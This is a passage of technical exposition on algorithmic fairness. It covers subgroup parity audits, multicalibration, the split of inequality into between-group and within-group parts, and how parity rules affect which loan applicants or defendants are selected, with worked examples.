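Methods that equalize one attribute at a time often make things worse for combinations of attributes. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examined cases in which a method had narrowed a race gap or a sex gap by at least one percentage point. In 69.9% of them, the gap between combinations of race and sex grew, or accuracy fell in the combination where it was lowest. That figure mixes two harms. One method, which adjusts thresholds to reach equalized odds, lowered accuracy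 by 13.3 percentage points both overall and in the worst-off combination. Because every combination lost a similar amount, this is a harsher version of levelling down rather than gerrymandering.

### The learner and the auditor

The obvious remedy is to require parity for combinations of attributes too, but ten yes-or-no attributes already give 1,024 combinations. The requirement also cannot cover every conceivable set of people, because any rule that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong, and a critic can always identify that set afterwards. Kearns and colleagues therefore fix a class of subgroups in advance, limited to those that a simple formula on protected attributes can pick out. The formula may be a combination such as "Black, female and over 60". It may also be linear, in which case it gives each attribute a weight, adds up the weighted values and includes everyone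 whose total is above a cut-off.

The rule must then satisfy, for every subgroup g in the class,

(share of the population in g) × (gap between g's rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ,

where γ is a tolerance that the institution chooses. The product on the left can be called the weighted gap. For the bank's Black men it is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The rate can be the selection rate or the false positive rate. (For false positive rates, the share counts only the unqualified members of g.)

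To find an accurate rule that meets the condition, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two programs:

1. The learner picks the rule with the fewest errors and ignores fairness.
2. The auditor searches the class for the subgroup with the largest weighted gap. If the gap exceeds γ, the auditor attaches a penalty to it.
3. The learner picks a new rule that takes all the penalties so far into account. If the bank accepts unqualified members of a subgroup too rarely compared with unqualified people in general, the penalty makes accepting them cheaper. If it accepts them too often, accepting them becomes more expensive.
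4. The auditor looks for the worst-treated subgroup again, judging the average of all the learner's rules up to that point, and the two programs repeat the last two steps.

The game takes many rounds because correcting a gap for one subgroup can open a gap in another. It settles when neither program can improve its position, and the error is then close to the lowest that the condition allows. The result is a random mix of the learner's rules, so an applicant's outcome can depend on which rule the bank draws.

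### Why an audit can miss the worst-treated subgroup

The auditor's search is hard because it amounts to a prediction problem. In the example, someone who knows only an applicant's race, or only their gender, can guess the bank's decision correctly half the time. Someone who guesses "accepted" for Black men and "refused" for everyone else is right 75% of the time, because they are wrong only about white women. A subgroup with an unusual rate always helps to predict decisions. Finding the worst-treated subgroup is therefore about as hard as finding the formula in the class that best predicts the decisions.

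Computer scientists call this agnostic learning, because nothing guarantees that any formula in the class fits well. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm solves it quickly on every dataset, even for simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing is equivalent to this problem and therefore just as hard. The equivalence also means that everyday methods such as linear regression, which often handle hard learning problems well, can serve as auditors. Such an auditor may find a gap but miss a larger one. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) instead uses an exact search, which will find the worst subgroup if it finishes but may take a very long time.

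A different problem is that the condition protects small subgroups less, because it multiplies each gap by the subgroup's size. Suppose γ is 0.005 and the bank accepts half of all applicants. The acceptance rate for a subgroup with 10% of the population can then differ from the overall rate by at most 5 percentage points, but the bank may refuse everyone in a subgroup with 1%. In Dwork and colleagues' example of the advertiser that shuts out everyone with AIDS, those people are about 0.1% of the population and the weighted gap is about 0.0009, so the advertiser would pass the test even if "has AIDS" were on the list of subgroups.

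The discount is there because gaps in small subgroups are hard to distinguish from chance. If a bank accepts 50% of a subgroup of 25 people, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, so a true gap of 15 points could easily look like chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes this as a limit on all such audits, because as subgroups get finer, the uncertainty of each estimate grows larger than the gap itself. Its method penalizes only gaps too large to be chance, so it does not penalize some real gaps in small subgroups. The worst-off subgroup can also change from one training run to another. When *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* compared runs that differed only in their random starting point, the subgroup with the lowest accuracy changed in 58.4% of cases.

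### Experiments with the game

Kearns and colleagues first tried the game on records of 1,994 US communities. The learner predicted which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime, and the auditor compared false positive rates across subgroups defined by 18 attributes, most of them racial. With no fairness requirement, the learner misclassified 12% of communities, and the largest weighted gap the auditor found was 0.025. Removing the gap entirely raised the error to 21%. That is a large increase, given that calling every community low-crime would be wrong 30% of the time, but there were many options between these two extremes.

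In a follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) asked whether parity on single attributes might be enough in practice. They compared the game, on four datasets, with a method that equalizes false positive rates for each attribute separately. On three datasets, including Adult, the simpler method left much larger subgroup gaps. On the fourth, which contained law school records, it did almost as well as the game. The number of protected attributes does not explain the exception, because Adult had three and the law school data had four.

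In the crime data, the game reduced the weighted gap from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the error rose from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup with a tenth of the population, this is equivalent to the gap falling from 26 percentage points to less than 5. To make sure that the auditor was not overlooking gaps, Kearns and colleagues also checked 400 subgroups by brute force, using only the shares of white and Black residents. At the start, 61% of these subgroups had a weighted gap above 0.02, and after about 1,300 rounds none was above 0.0028. One correction is not enough because the bias can change direction between rounds. The first rule wrongly labelled mostly white communities as violent too often, the seventh did this to mostly Black communities, and by the thirteenth the bias had flipped back.

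These results come from the training data, so they don't show that the gaps would stay closed for new cases. On Adult, the game had not settled after 180,000 rounds, although some of the rules it produced along the way were useful compromises. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) also objects to the linear subgroups in these experiments, which are harder to interpret than combinations such as "white women over 60". A linear subgroup contains everyone whose weighted attributes add up to more than some number, so a court or regulator would struggle to say who had been wronged.

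### Multicalibration

Multicalibration concerns the accuracy of scores instead of the equality of rates. A score is calibrated for a group if about 70% of members with a score of 0.7 repay their loans, and likewise for every other score. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, point out that a lender can satisfy this for a poor community by giving everyone in it the community's average repayment rate, so that people likely to repay score no better than people who aren't. Multicalibration requires scores to be approximately calibrated in every subgroup of a large class. These subgroups can be defined by any recorded information, not only protected attributes. If some simple formula identifies the people likely to repay, the lender has to score them accurately.

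Scores can be right on average in each subgroup and still be wrong for individuals. Suppose everyone in a group has a 50% chance of repaying, and the lender gives half of them a score of 1 and the other half a score of 0. The average is correct, but the lender has given different scores to people who are equally likely to repay. The gerrymandering bank does this to its Black applicants if the men and women among them are equally likely to repay. Multicalibration rules this out by checking each score separately in each subgroup.

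The algorithm starts by giving everyone a score of 0.50, then looks for a subgroup whose members share a score that differs from their actual repayment rate. Suppose 1,000 applicants have a score of 0.50 and 500 of them repay, so the score is right overall. They include 200 women over 50, of whom 140 (70%) repay, so the algorithm raises these women's scores by 0.20. That leaves 800 applicants with a score of 0.50, but only 360 of them (45%) repay, so a later step lowers their scores to 0.45.

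Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that the number of corrections is limited, because each one brings the scores closer to the truth. For the 200 women, the sum of squared differences between score and outcome (1 for repaying, 0 for not) falls from 50 to 42. They also proved that a multicalibrated score can be almost as accurate as any score the lender had before. In the worst case, finding the subgroup to correct is as hard as auditing for parity, for the same reason.

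Multicalibration is not a form of group parity, because accurate scores and a single cut-off will usually select two subgroups at different rates if their base rates differ. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this with the example of Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease that is more common among Ashkenazi Jews. They argue that a company predicting Tay-Sachs risk should neither lower its predictions for Ashkenazi customers to equalize error rates nor give them all the same prediction. They concede that the guarantee means little if a group has too few past borrowers to learn from, and that it does not correct bias in the records.

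### The cost in data, accuracy and time

The amount of data that multicalibration needs grows slowly with the number of subgroups. In the original proof, squaring the number of subgroups roughly doubles the amount of data that suffices. Greater accuracy requires much more data, since halving the tolerated error multiplies the amount by about 45. Later work reduced this growth for a milder measure, which averages the error over scores. According to *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026), the data needed for this measure grow with the cube of the precision, so halving the error takes about eight times the data, compared with four times when estimating an ordinary average. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth, even when the class contains few subgroups.

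Whether the corrections are worth making also depends on how good the scores were to begin with. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) tested this on a large scale. According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), the 2024 paper found that on some tasks, standard calibration of the whole population gave better results in the subgroups than holding back part of the data for multicalibration.

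*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods on 11 datasets. The researchers, most of whom work at Meta, developed one of the methods themselves. Their method needs only the features that might define subgroups, not a list of the subgroups. It trains decision trees to find regions where the current scores are wrong, corrects the scores, and repeats this until accuracy on held-out data stops improving. The table gives the average reduction in multicalibration error, which measures the strongest evidence of miscalibration in any subgroup.

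| Method | Fewer than 15 subgroups named in advance | Many subgroups not named in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | 36% | 1.4% |
| Standard calibration (isotonic regression) | 16% | 9.6% |
| MCGrad | 54% | 56.1% |

The original algorithm helped the subgroups on its list and did almost nothing for the others. It increased the error for unlisted subgroups on four of the 11 datasets. A standard measure of how well a model picks out positive cases also fell by 5% on average, so the near-zero drop in performance described in the theorem did not carry over to these experiments. With 1,000 subgroups, the algorithm took about 5,000 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 20 for MCGrad.

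Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models. In live tests it beat the existing calibration method on 24 of 27 models, and on another platform it improved a standard measure of prediction error for 88.7% of 120 models. These figures measure overall accuracy and calibration, and Tax and colleagues don't report whether any particular subgroup was better off in these deployments. The results do suggest that companies can adopt multicalibration without sacrificing performance. Some theoretical support comes from a 2026 proof, reported in LSE's *Beyond average*, that the remaining multicalibration error in methods of this type shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

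### People whom subgroup guarantees leave out

A fairness guarantee for a class of subgroups does not protect people whose subgroup is not in it. If an auditor has data on race and gender but not on disability, a bank can refuse every disabled applicant and still pass the audit. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness for Skin Cancer Detection* (2025) criticizes multicalibration methods for checking only a predefined list of subgroups, and points to a test that covers all subgroups in the audit data. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) goes further and enforces consistency for every subgroup in the dataset, but its model makes no prediction where it cannot achieve this, so someone has to decide those cases another way. Neither approach covers subgroups defined by unrecorded attributes.

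Finer subgroups also leave room for unfairness within each subgroup. Some differences within groups become differences between groups, which raises the between-group share of total inequality, but members of the smallest subgroups can still lose out to each other. As with the four loans in group B, parity fixes how many of them the bank selects but not which ones. The random mix of rules produced by the learner and auditor game can also select a weaker applicant over a stronger one.

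Multicalibration has a similar gap. The original algorithm rounds scores to a limited number of values, so members of the smallest subgroup who share a value are tied even if their chances of repaying differ. A correction can even put two people in the wrong order. Suppose that of the 200 women over 50 whose scores rose from 0.50 to 0.70, half have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 50% chance. The average is 70%, so the correction is right for the subgroup. But a woman with a 50% chance now ranks above another woman over 50 who has a 60% chance and a score of 0.60, although the original scores ranked these two correctly. The algorithm would detect the error only if the class contained a smaller subgroup that separated the women with a 90% chance from those with a 50% chance.

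In principle, an institution could keep dividing subgroups until each contained one person. Kearns and colleagues note that equal error rates at that level correspond to a known standard of individual fairness, under which a less qualified person is never favoured over a more qualified one. Meeting that standard requires assumptions about how qualification depends on the data, and the subgroup methods were designed to avoid such assumptions.

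## Splitting total inequality into between-group and within-group parts

An audit that compares subgroups cannot detect unfairness inside the smallest subgroup. In *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) measure both kinds of unfairness on one scale. They score how much each person benefits from a decision, apply an index that economists use to measure income inequality, and split the total exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within groups. They also proved a result that seems to show that reducing between-group inequality increases within-group inequality. Their work concerns inequality within groups and has little to do with the order within them.

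### The benefit function and the index

Let y = 1 if a person is qualified and ŷ = 1 if the algorithm selects them. The person's benefit is

b = ŷ − y + 1.

Everyone the algorithm judges correctly has a benefit of 1. An unqualified person who gets a loan has a benefit of 2, and a qualified person who is refused has a benefit of 0. Benefit here means what people get relative to what they deserve, so a qualified person who gets a loan and an unqualified person who is refused count as equally well off.

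The index is the generalized entropy index with its parameter α set to 2. For n people with average benefit μ,

I = 1/(2n) × Σ [(bᵢ/μ)² − 1],

which is the variance of the benefits divided by twice the square of their average. It is zero when everyone has the same benefit. It falls when some benefit moves from a person with more to a person with less, provided they don't change places. Doubling everybody's benefit leaves it unchanged, and so does copying the whole population.

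Suppose group g has n_g members, an average benefit of μ_g and an inequality of I_g among its own members. Then I is the sum of two parts:

- between groups: ½ Σ (n_g/n) × [(μ_g/μ)² − 1]
- within groups: Σ (n_g/n) × (μ_g/μ)² × I_g

The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their group's average. The within-group part adds up the inequality inside each group, with more weight on groups that are large or have a high average. The better-known Gini coefficient does not split exactly into these two parts.

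Speicher and colleagues illustrate the index with ten people in three groups and a classifier called C1.

| Group | Qualified (y) | Selected by C1 (ŷ) | Benefits | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 2, 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 |

The overall average is 1 and the squared benefits add up to 14, so the total is (14 − 10)/20 = 0.2. The between-group part is ½ × (0.2 × 1² + 0.4 × 1.25² + 0.4 × 0.75² − 1) = 0.025. Within groups, group 1 has no inequality. Group 2 has an inequality of 0.22 and a weight of 0.625, which gives 0.1375, and group 3 has 0.167 and a weight of 0.225, which gives 0.0375. The within-group part is therefore 0.175, and 0.025 + 0.175 = 0.2. (A later figure in the paper has the 0s and 2s the wrong way round, which happens not to change the results.)

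C1 selects half of each group, so it satisfies statistical parity. Its between-group part is still not zero, because a group's average benefit equals its selection rate minus its base rate, plus 1. In group 2 that is 50% − 25% + 1 = 1.25. The between-group part is zero when the selection rate differs from the base rate by the same amount in every group. Jin, Gim and colleagues (2022) call this condition "equal benefit" in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*, and prove that equalized odds guarantees it if the groups have equal base rates, but not in general.

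A second classifier in the same example, C2, selects 50%, 25% and 75% of the three groups. These rates equal the groups' base rates, so the between-group part of C2's inequality is zero. Its total inequality is 0.3, all of it within groups. Someone who looked only at the between-group part would choose C2, even though it misjudges six of the ten people and C1 misjudges four.

### The index applied to eight loans

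The bank with eight loans and twenty applicants gives these values:

| Who gets the eight loans | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's top six, B's top two | 0.006 | 0.111 | 0.117 |
| A's top four, B's top four | 0.006 | 0.111 | 0.117 |
| A's top four, B's bottom four | 0.006 | 0.296 | 0.302 |
| A's top five, B's top three | 0 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

The unconstrained choice in the first row and statistical parity in the second produce the same figures and differ only in which group has the lower average benefit. Lending to B's bottom four nearly triples the within-group part, so the index reflects careless or malicious selection when it leads to mistakes.

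Like the group criteria, the index does not change when a bank departs from its ranking without making any mistakes. If B's two loans in the first row went to the applicants ranked third and sixth, every figure would stay the same, because those applicants would also repay. The index depends only on the list of benefits, not on who receives each one, a property economists call anonymity. This makes sense for incomes, but it means the index cannot show whether a bank followed its own scores.

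### What Proposition 3.3 proves

Let F be the classifier with the lowest total inequality among those that meet some accuracy requirement, with ties broken by the lowest between-group part. Let P be a classifier from the same set with the lowest between-group part. By Proposition 3.3, if F and P have different between-group parts, then P has more inequality within groups and more inequality in total than F.

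P has the lowest between-group part, so if P and F differ in that part, P's must be lower. P's total must then be higher than F's. Otherwise P would also have the lowest total, and the tie-break would have picked P instead of F because P's between-group part is lower. Since P has less inequality between groups and more in total, it must have more within groups.

This argument applies to any total with two parts. Minimising one part alone leaves the other larger than minimising the total would, unless both aims lead to the same choice. A designer who minimised only within-group inequality would likewise end up with more inequality between groups than one who minimised the total.

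Speicher and colleagues write that optimising for group fairness alone "will certainly increase unfairness within groups". That is true relative to F, the classifier with the lowest total inequality, but hardly anyone starts from F. A bank normally starts from a model trained for accuracy, which may have more of both kinds of inequality than necessary. In the loan example, going from A's top six and B's top two to A's top five and B's top three removes the between-group part and halves the within-group part. The proposition therefore does not imply that adding a parity constraint to an ordinary model raises within-group inequality. Whether it does is an empirical question, although Speicher and colleagues did see such a rise among white defendants when they constrained a model on COMPAS.

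When the number of selections is fixed, the average benefit is fixed too, and total inequality depends only on how many people the bank misjudges. The most accurate classifier therefore has the lowest total inequality. If a rule makes more mistakes than that classifier but has a smaller between-group part, it must have a larger within-group part. The bank could reduce both parts because its scores were imperfect. Lending to A's top six and B's top two misjudged four people, while the five-three split misjudged two.

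### Finer groups

Dividing groups further, for example by gender as well as race, never lowers the between-group part (Proposition 3.4). If everyone received the average benefit of their smaller group, the remaining inequality would be the between-group part for the finer division. This equals the between-group part for race plus a term for inequality between men and women of the same race, which cannot be negative.

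Changing the groups can move all the inequality from the within-group part to the between-group part. Kearns and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends to every Black man and every white woman and to nobody else. Suppose a loan counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. If the groups are Black and white, their averages are equal and all the inequality is within groups. If the same loans are grouped by the four combinations of race and gender, everybody in a group gets the same result and all the inequality is between groups. A claim that most unfairness lies within groups therefore depends partly on which groups somebody chose to compare.

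### Why the between-group part was so small on COMPAS

Speicher and colleagues trained three standard models on 5,786 defendants in the COMPAS data and divided the defendants by race and gender. They treated a prediction that a defendant would not reoffend as the favourable outcome, and varied the cut-off from giving everyone that prediction to giving it to nobody. With logistic regression, total inequality reached about 0.6, while the between-group part never exceeded about 0.01.

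The 0.6 is the total inequality when the model labels everyone high risk. Total inequality rose as the model gave more people that label, so this was its highest value. About 55% of the defendants did not reoffend and have a benefit of 0 under this rule, while the other 45% have a benefit of 1. The index is then ½ × (1/0.45 − 1) = 0.61, regardless of what the model learned. With its ordinary predictions, the trained model had a total of 0.145.

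Even so, the between-group part is small. Suppose everyone is labelled high risk, and two groups of equal size have reoffending rates of 51% and 39%, like Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. Their average benefits are 0.51 and 0.39, and the between-group part is ½ × (0.06/0.45)² = 0.009. The difference in reoffending rates, which was central to the COMPAS dispute, therefore accounts for about 1.5% of total inequality.

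One reason is that the index squares differences, so halving a gap between groups divides its contribution by four. Using standard deviations instead of variances, the 1.5% would be 12%.

The other reason is that the outcomes are yes or no. In the benefit function that Speicher and colleagues use for statistical parity, a loan counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. The unconstrained bank lends to 60% of A and 20% of B, yet only a sixth of the inequality (0.125 of 0.75) is between groups. The rest is within groups, because some people in each group get a loan and others don't. If the bank instead held a lottery that gave everyone in A a 60% chance of a loan and everyone in B a 20% chance, all the inequality in people's chances would be between groups, but five-sixths of the inequality in the resulting loans would be within groups.

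With this benefit function, within-group inequality can rise simply because between-group inequality falls. If s is the overall share of people who get a loan, total inequality is ½ × (1/s − 1), no matter who gets the loans. If a bank moves to statistical parity and still makes eight loans, the total therefore stays the same. The between-group part falls from 0.125 to 0, so the within-group part has to rise from 0.625 to 0.75. This happens even if the bank picks the best applicants in each group, so the increase is not evidence that it treats anyone worse than a weaker member of their own group.

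Speicher and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the between-group share is small because there are far fewer groups than people. They tested this by dividing the defendants by race, gender and age, and found that the share grew with the number of groups. But Proposition 3.4 already guarantees that the share cannot shrink when groups are divided further. The number of people cannot matter by itself, because copying the whole population leaves the between-group and within-group parts unchanged. The share also depends on how a model treats the groups. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was about as accurate as the other two models and had similar total inequality, but its between-group share was much smaller for some divisions.

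### The economists' debate about small shares

Economists faced the same puzzle with incomes. *The Policy Significance of Inequality Decompositions* (Kanbur, 2003) reports that differences between races or between men and women usually account for less than 15% of total inequality. Some economists had concluded that governments should focus less on gaps between groups and more on inequality within them. Kanbur thinks this does not follow. People may care about their group's position as well as their own, and a gap due only to race may be unacceptable however little it adds to the total. Household surveys may also overstate inequality within groups because they miss what members share, such as safe streets or a temple. And choosing between two policies requires knowing what each one costs and achieves, which a decomposition does not show.

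Elbers, Lanjouw and colleagues (2005), in *Re-Interpreting Sub-Group Inequality Decompositions*, object to dividing between-group inequality by total inequality, because this compares a few groups with an imaginary society in which each household is its own group. Their example is a country of poor serfs and rich landlords. At first all serfs have one income and all landlords another, so all inequality is between groups. If some serfs and some landlords then become slightly richer than others in their group through luck, the between-group share falls, even though the richest serf is still far poorer than the poorest landlord.

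They propose dividing instead by the largest between-group inequality possible with the same incomes, the same group sizes and the same order of groups from poorest to richest. To find it, they assign the lowest incomes to the poorest group, the next lowest to the second poorest, and so on. For race and ethnicity, this raises the share from 38% to more than 50% in South Africa and from about 17% to 36% in Panama, but only from 16% to 20% in Brazil. Lanjouw and Rao (2011), in *Revisiting Between-Group Inequality Measurement*, used an adapted measure of this kind in two Indian villages. In one village, it showed that the largest scheduled caste group had not shared in the village's growing prosperity, which the standard decomposition would not have shown.

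The new benchmark raises the bank's between-group share from 17% of the total to 25% of the possible maximum, because the between-group part is 0.125 and would be 0.5 if all eight loans went to A. In the calculation with reoffending rates of 51% and 39%, the share rises only from 1.5% to 1.8%, so a small share on COMPAS is not just an effect of the benchmark. With yes-or-no outcomes and squared differences, a gap of 12 percentage points is small next to the spread inside each group. But, as Kanbur argues about incomes, a small share does not make the gap unimportant.

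### When approving everyone minimises the index

The benefit function treats an undeserved loan as twice as good as a correct decision, so a less accurate rule can have a lower inequality index. Speicher and colleagues give an example in an appendix (Example A.1). Suppose all applicants look the same to the bank and only 10% of them would repay. The most accurate rule is to refuse everyone, which is right 90% of the time. Benefits are then 0 for the tenth who would have repaid and 1 for the rest, and the index is 0.056. If the bank lends to everyone instead, it is right only 10% of the time, but benefits are 1 for the tenth who repay and 2 for the rest, and the index falls to 0.012. The gap between the two groups is one unit in both cases, but it counts for less when the average benefit is higher because the index divides by the square of the average. Approving everyone has the lowest index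 of any rule in this example, so the rule with the lowest index can be almost completely inaccurate.

The same thing happens with COMPAS. Predicting that nobody will reoffend gives about 55% of the defendants a benefit of 1 and 45% a benefit of 2, for an index of about 0.06. That is less than half the 0.145 of the trained logistic regression, which is right 66% of the time. A court that chose the model with the lowest index would therefore predict that nobody will reoffend instead of using the trained model. A bank that has to make exactly eight loans does not have this problem, because it cannot raise the average benefit by approving more people.

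The size of the index also depends on how one scales the benefits. Jin and colleagues allow scales other than 0, 1 and 2, but warn that some make the index so small that unfairness becomes hard to see. If C1's benefits were 1, 2 and 3 instead, its total inequality would fall from 0.2 to 0.05, but the between-group part would still be an eighth of the total.

The parameter α is another choice. A lower α puts more weight on the people with the least, and a higher one on the people with the most. In *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the index to the attention that recommender systems give to sellers and creators. Changing α often reversed the ranking of fairness methods, so which method is fairest can depend on α. With the original benefit function, α cannot be 0, because the formula then takes the logarithm of each benefit, and everyone who is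 wrongly refused has a benefit of 0, which has no logarithm.

### Kasy and Abebe on merit and inequality

Speicher and colleagues compare what people get with what they deserve. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, question the idea of desert. They point out that "merit" in fairness criteria usually means whatever the decision-maker wants, such as productivity for an employer. If productivity is a yes-or-no matter, and an employer predicts it perfectly and hires everyone who is worth the wage, predictive parity holds automatically, however unequal the results are.

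Kasy and Abebe draw three objections from this. Criteria based on merit accept any inequality that merit explains. They also consider only the decision at hand, ignoring whether it adds to or reduces inequality in the wider population. And they compare groups, so they ignore inequality within groups. Kasy and Abebe aim these objections at criteria such as predictive parity and equalized odds. Statistical parity does not refer to merit, and they set it apart, although the third objection also applies to it. A later review, *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* (Kasy, 2024), proposes asking instead how a decision changes people's welfare, both across and within groups.

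To compare the aims formally, Kasy and Abebe imagine that an employer slightly changes the chance of hiring people with features x, by an amount dw(x). The effects are averages over all applicants:

- change in profit = E[dw(X) × l(X)]
- change in the parity gap = E[dw(X) × p(X)]
- change in inequality = E[dw(X) × n(X)]

The parity gap is the average productivity of people hired from one group minus that of people hired from the other, so predictive parity holds when it is zero. The weight l(x) is a person's expected productivity minus the wage. The weight p(x) depends on whether the person is more or less productive than those the employer already hires from their group. The weight n(x) depends on how the job changes the person's income. If variance is the measure of inequality, n(x) is the expected change in the squared distance between the person's income and the average, so hiring a poor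 person usually lowers inequality and hiring a rich one raises it. The three weights can differ, so a change can close the parity gap while increasing inequality.

One of their examples concerns inequality within a group and can be illustrated with eight applicants. Four women have productivities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, four men have productivities of 1, 1, 2 and 2, and the wage is 0.7. The employer hires everyone with a productivity of at least 1. The women it hires have an average productivity of 2 and the men 1.5, so predictive parity fails. If the law requires parity, the employer rejects the two men with a productivity of 1, which raises the average for hired men to 2.

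Each person's income is their productivity, plus 1 if they are hired. The reform changes the men's incomes from 2, 2, 3 and 3 to 1, 1, 3 and 3 and leaves the women's unchanged. The variance of all eight incomes rises from about 1.2 to 1.6, and the entire increase is among the men. The gap between the men's and women's averages stays at 0.25, but it now favours the women instead of the men. This is levelling down, since two men lose and nobody gains. The reform preserves the within-group order because the men who lose their jobs are the less productive ones.

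The employer could instead have achieved parity by hiring the woman with a productivity of 0 as well. Both averages would then have been 1.5, nobody would have lost a job, and the variance would have fallen to 0.75. Hiring her would have cost the employer 0.7, whereas turning away two men, who each brought in 0.3 more than their wage, cost 0.6. Inequality rises in the example because the employer is free to choose the cheapest way to comply. At a slightly lower wage, hiring the woman would have been cheaper.

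Kasy and Abebe also used the COMPAS data to estimate how risk scores affect time in jail. They compared the actual scores with two alternatives. In the first, every Black defendant's score is one point lower and every white defendant's is one point higher. In the second, prediction is perfect.

| | Adjusted by race | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended among those scored above 4, Black / white | 67% / 55% | 64% / 60% | 100% / 100% |
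| Average days in jail, Black / white | 49 / 37 | 53 / 29 | 66 / 43 |
| Range of the middle half of jail times, in days | 24 | 25 | 60 |

Predictive parity improves from left to right in the table, while jail times become more unequal. Kasy and Abebe conclude that inequality rises both between and within races at each step, but the table supports only part of this. The racial gap in jail time roughly doubles at the first step, from 12 to 24 days, then stays about the same. The spread is for all defendants together, so it does not show how much inequality there is within each race. The estimates also assume that, among defendants with the same recorded features, the score is unrelated to anything else that affects jail time, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption.

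In *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024) looked for the selections that maximise total welfare when gains to worse-off people count for more, and asked which parity criteria those selections satisfy. The best selections sometimes satisfy statistical parity and equal opportunity, but often depart from them. They found predictive parity to be of little use. They assume that an institution always selects the members of a group who would benefit most, so their results do not cover careless selection within a group.

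## Which members of a group are selected under each parity rule

If a bank always lent to the strongest applicants in each group, parity could never harm the within-group order. Whether a profit-seeking bank would do so depends on which parity rule it must follow and whether it may consider group membership.

### Statistical parity and equal opportunity

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, worked out the best rules for judges who decide which defendants to detain before trial. They measure the value of a rule by the average over all defendants of

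d × (p − c).

Here d is a defendant's chance of detention, p is the probability that the defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and c is the number of violent crimes that detaining one person must prevent, on average, to be justified. For a bank, d would be the chance of a loan, p the probability of repayment, and c the repayment probability at which a loan breaks even. With no parity rule, the best policy is to select everyone whose p is above c.

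Statistical parity fixes the share of each group that the institution selects. For any given share, the average is highest if the institution selects the people with the highest p in each group. The best rule therefore applies a separate threshold to each group and never selects a lower-ranked member over a higher-ranked one of the same group.

Thresholds are also best when the rule equalizes false positive rates, though the proof takes another step. Suppose a bank lends to some applicants with a 0.5 chance of repaying and refuses others in the same group with a 0.9 chance. Dropping one applicant at 0.5 reduces the expected number of false positives by 0.5. The bank can then accept five applicants at 0.9, who add 0.1 each. The false positive rate stays the same, while the expected number of qualified borrowers rises by four. Any selection that departs from the ranking by chance of repaying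 can be improved in this way until it becomes a threshold.

A similar exchange works for equal opportunity, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues do not cover. Nine applicants at 0.5 include 4.5 qualified people on average, and so do five applicants at 0.9. Replacing the nine with the five leaves the true positive rate unchanged and reduces the expected number of defaults from 4.5 to 0.5. Hardt and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different argument. In each group, only one cut-off produces a given true positive rate, so the bank only has to find the common rate with the lowest total cost. Hardt and colleagues also prove that if the scores are as accurate as the available information allows, the bank cannot do better by using the applicants' full records.

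These proofs assume that each group has people at every score. In a small group, the bank may have to tolerate a slight gap or draw lots among people exactly at the cut-off.

Under group-specific thresholds, some defendants are still detained while riskier defendants of another race go free, but this doesn't happen between defendants of the same race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effects for 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County, assuming that judges detain 30% of them. Under statistical parity, 17% of the detained defendants would have gone free under a single cut-off for everyone, and released defendants would commit an estimated 9% more violent crime than under that cut-off. With equal false positive rates, the figures were 14% and 7%.

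The theorems describe what an institution would do if it wanted to select well. A bank could still fill one group's places by lottery, but it would earn less.

### Predictive parity can exclude the best applicants

Predictive parity requires that the same share of borrowers repay in each group. Suppose four people from each group apply to a bank, which gains p − 0.4 from a loan and must lend to at least one person in each group.

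| | Chances of repaying | Loans with no parity rule | Loans under predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | all four | 0.6 and 0.5 |
| Group B | 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.5 |
| Average chance among borrowers, A / B | | 0.70 / 0.55 | 0.55 / 0.55 |
| Bank's total gain | | 1.5 | 0.6 |

With no parity rule, the bank lends to everyone whose chance of repaying is above 0.4. Its borrowers in A are then more likely to repay than those in B, so predictive parity fails. The bank cannot fix this by changing whom it lends to in B, where even the best applicant has only a 0.6 chance of repaying. It has to lower the average in A, and does so by refusing A's two best applicants.

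No rule that selects A's applicants in order of rank would work here, because lending to the top one, two, three or four gives an average of at least 0.7, which B cannot reach. The result is also levelling down, because A's two best applicants lose their loans and B's applicants get the same as before. Without the requirement to serve both groups, the bank would stop lending to B, since lending to all of A brings in 1.2.

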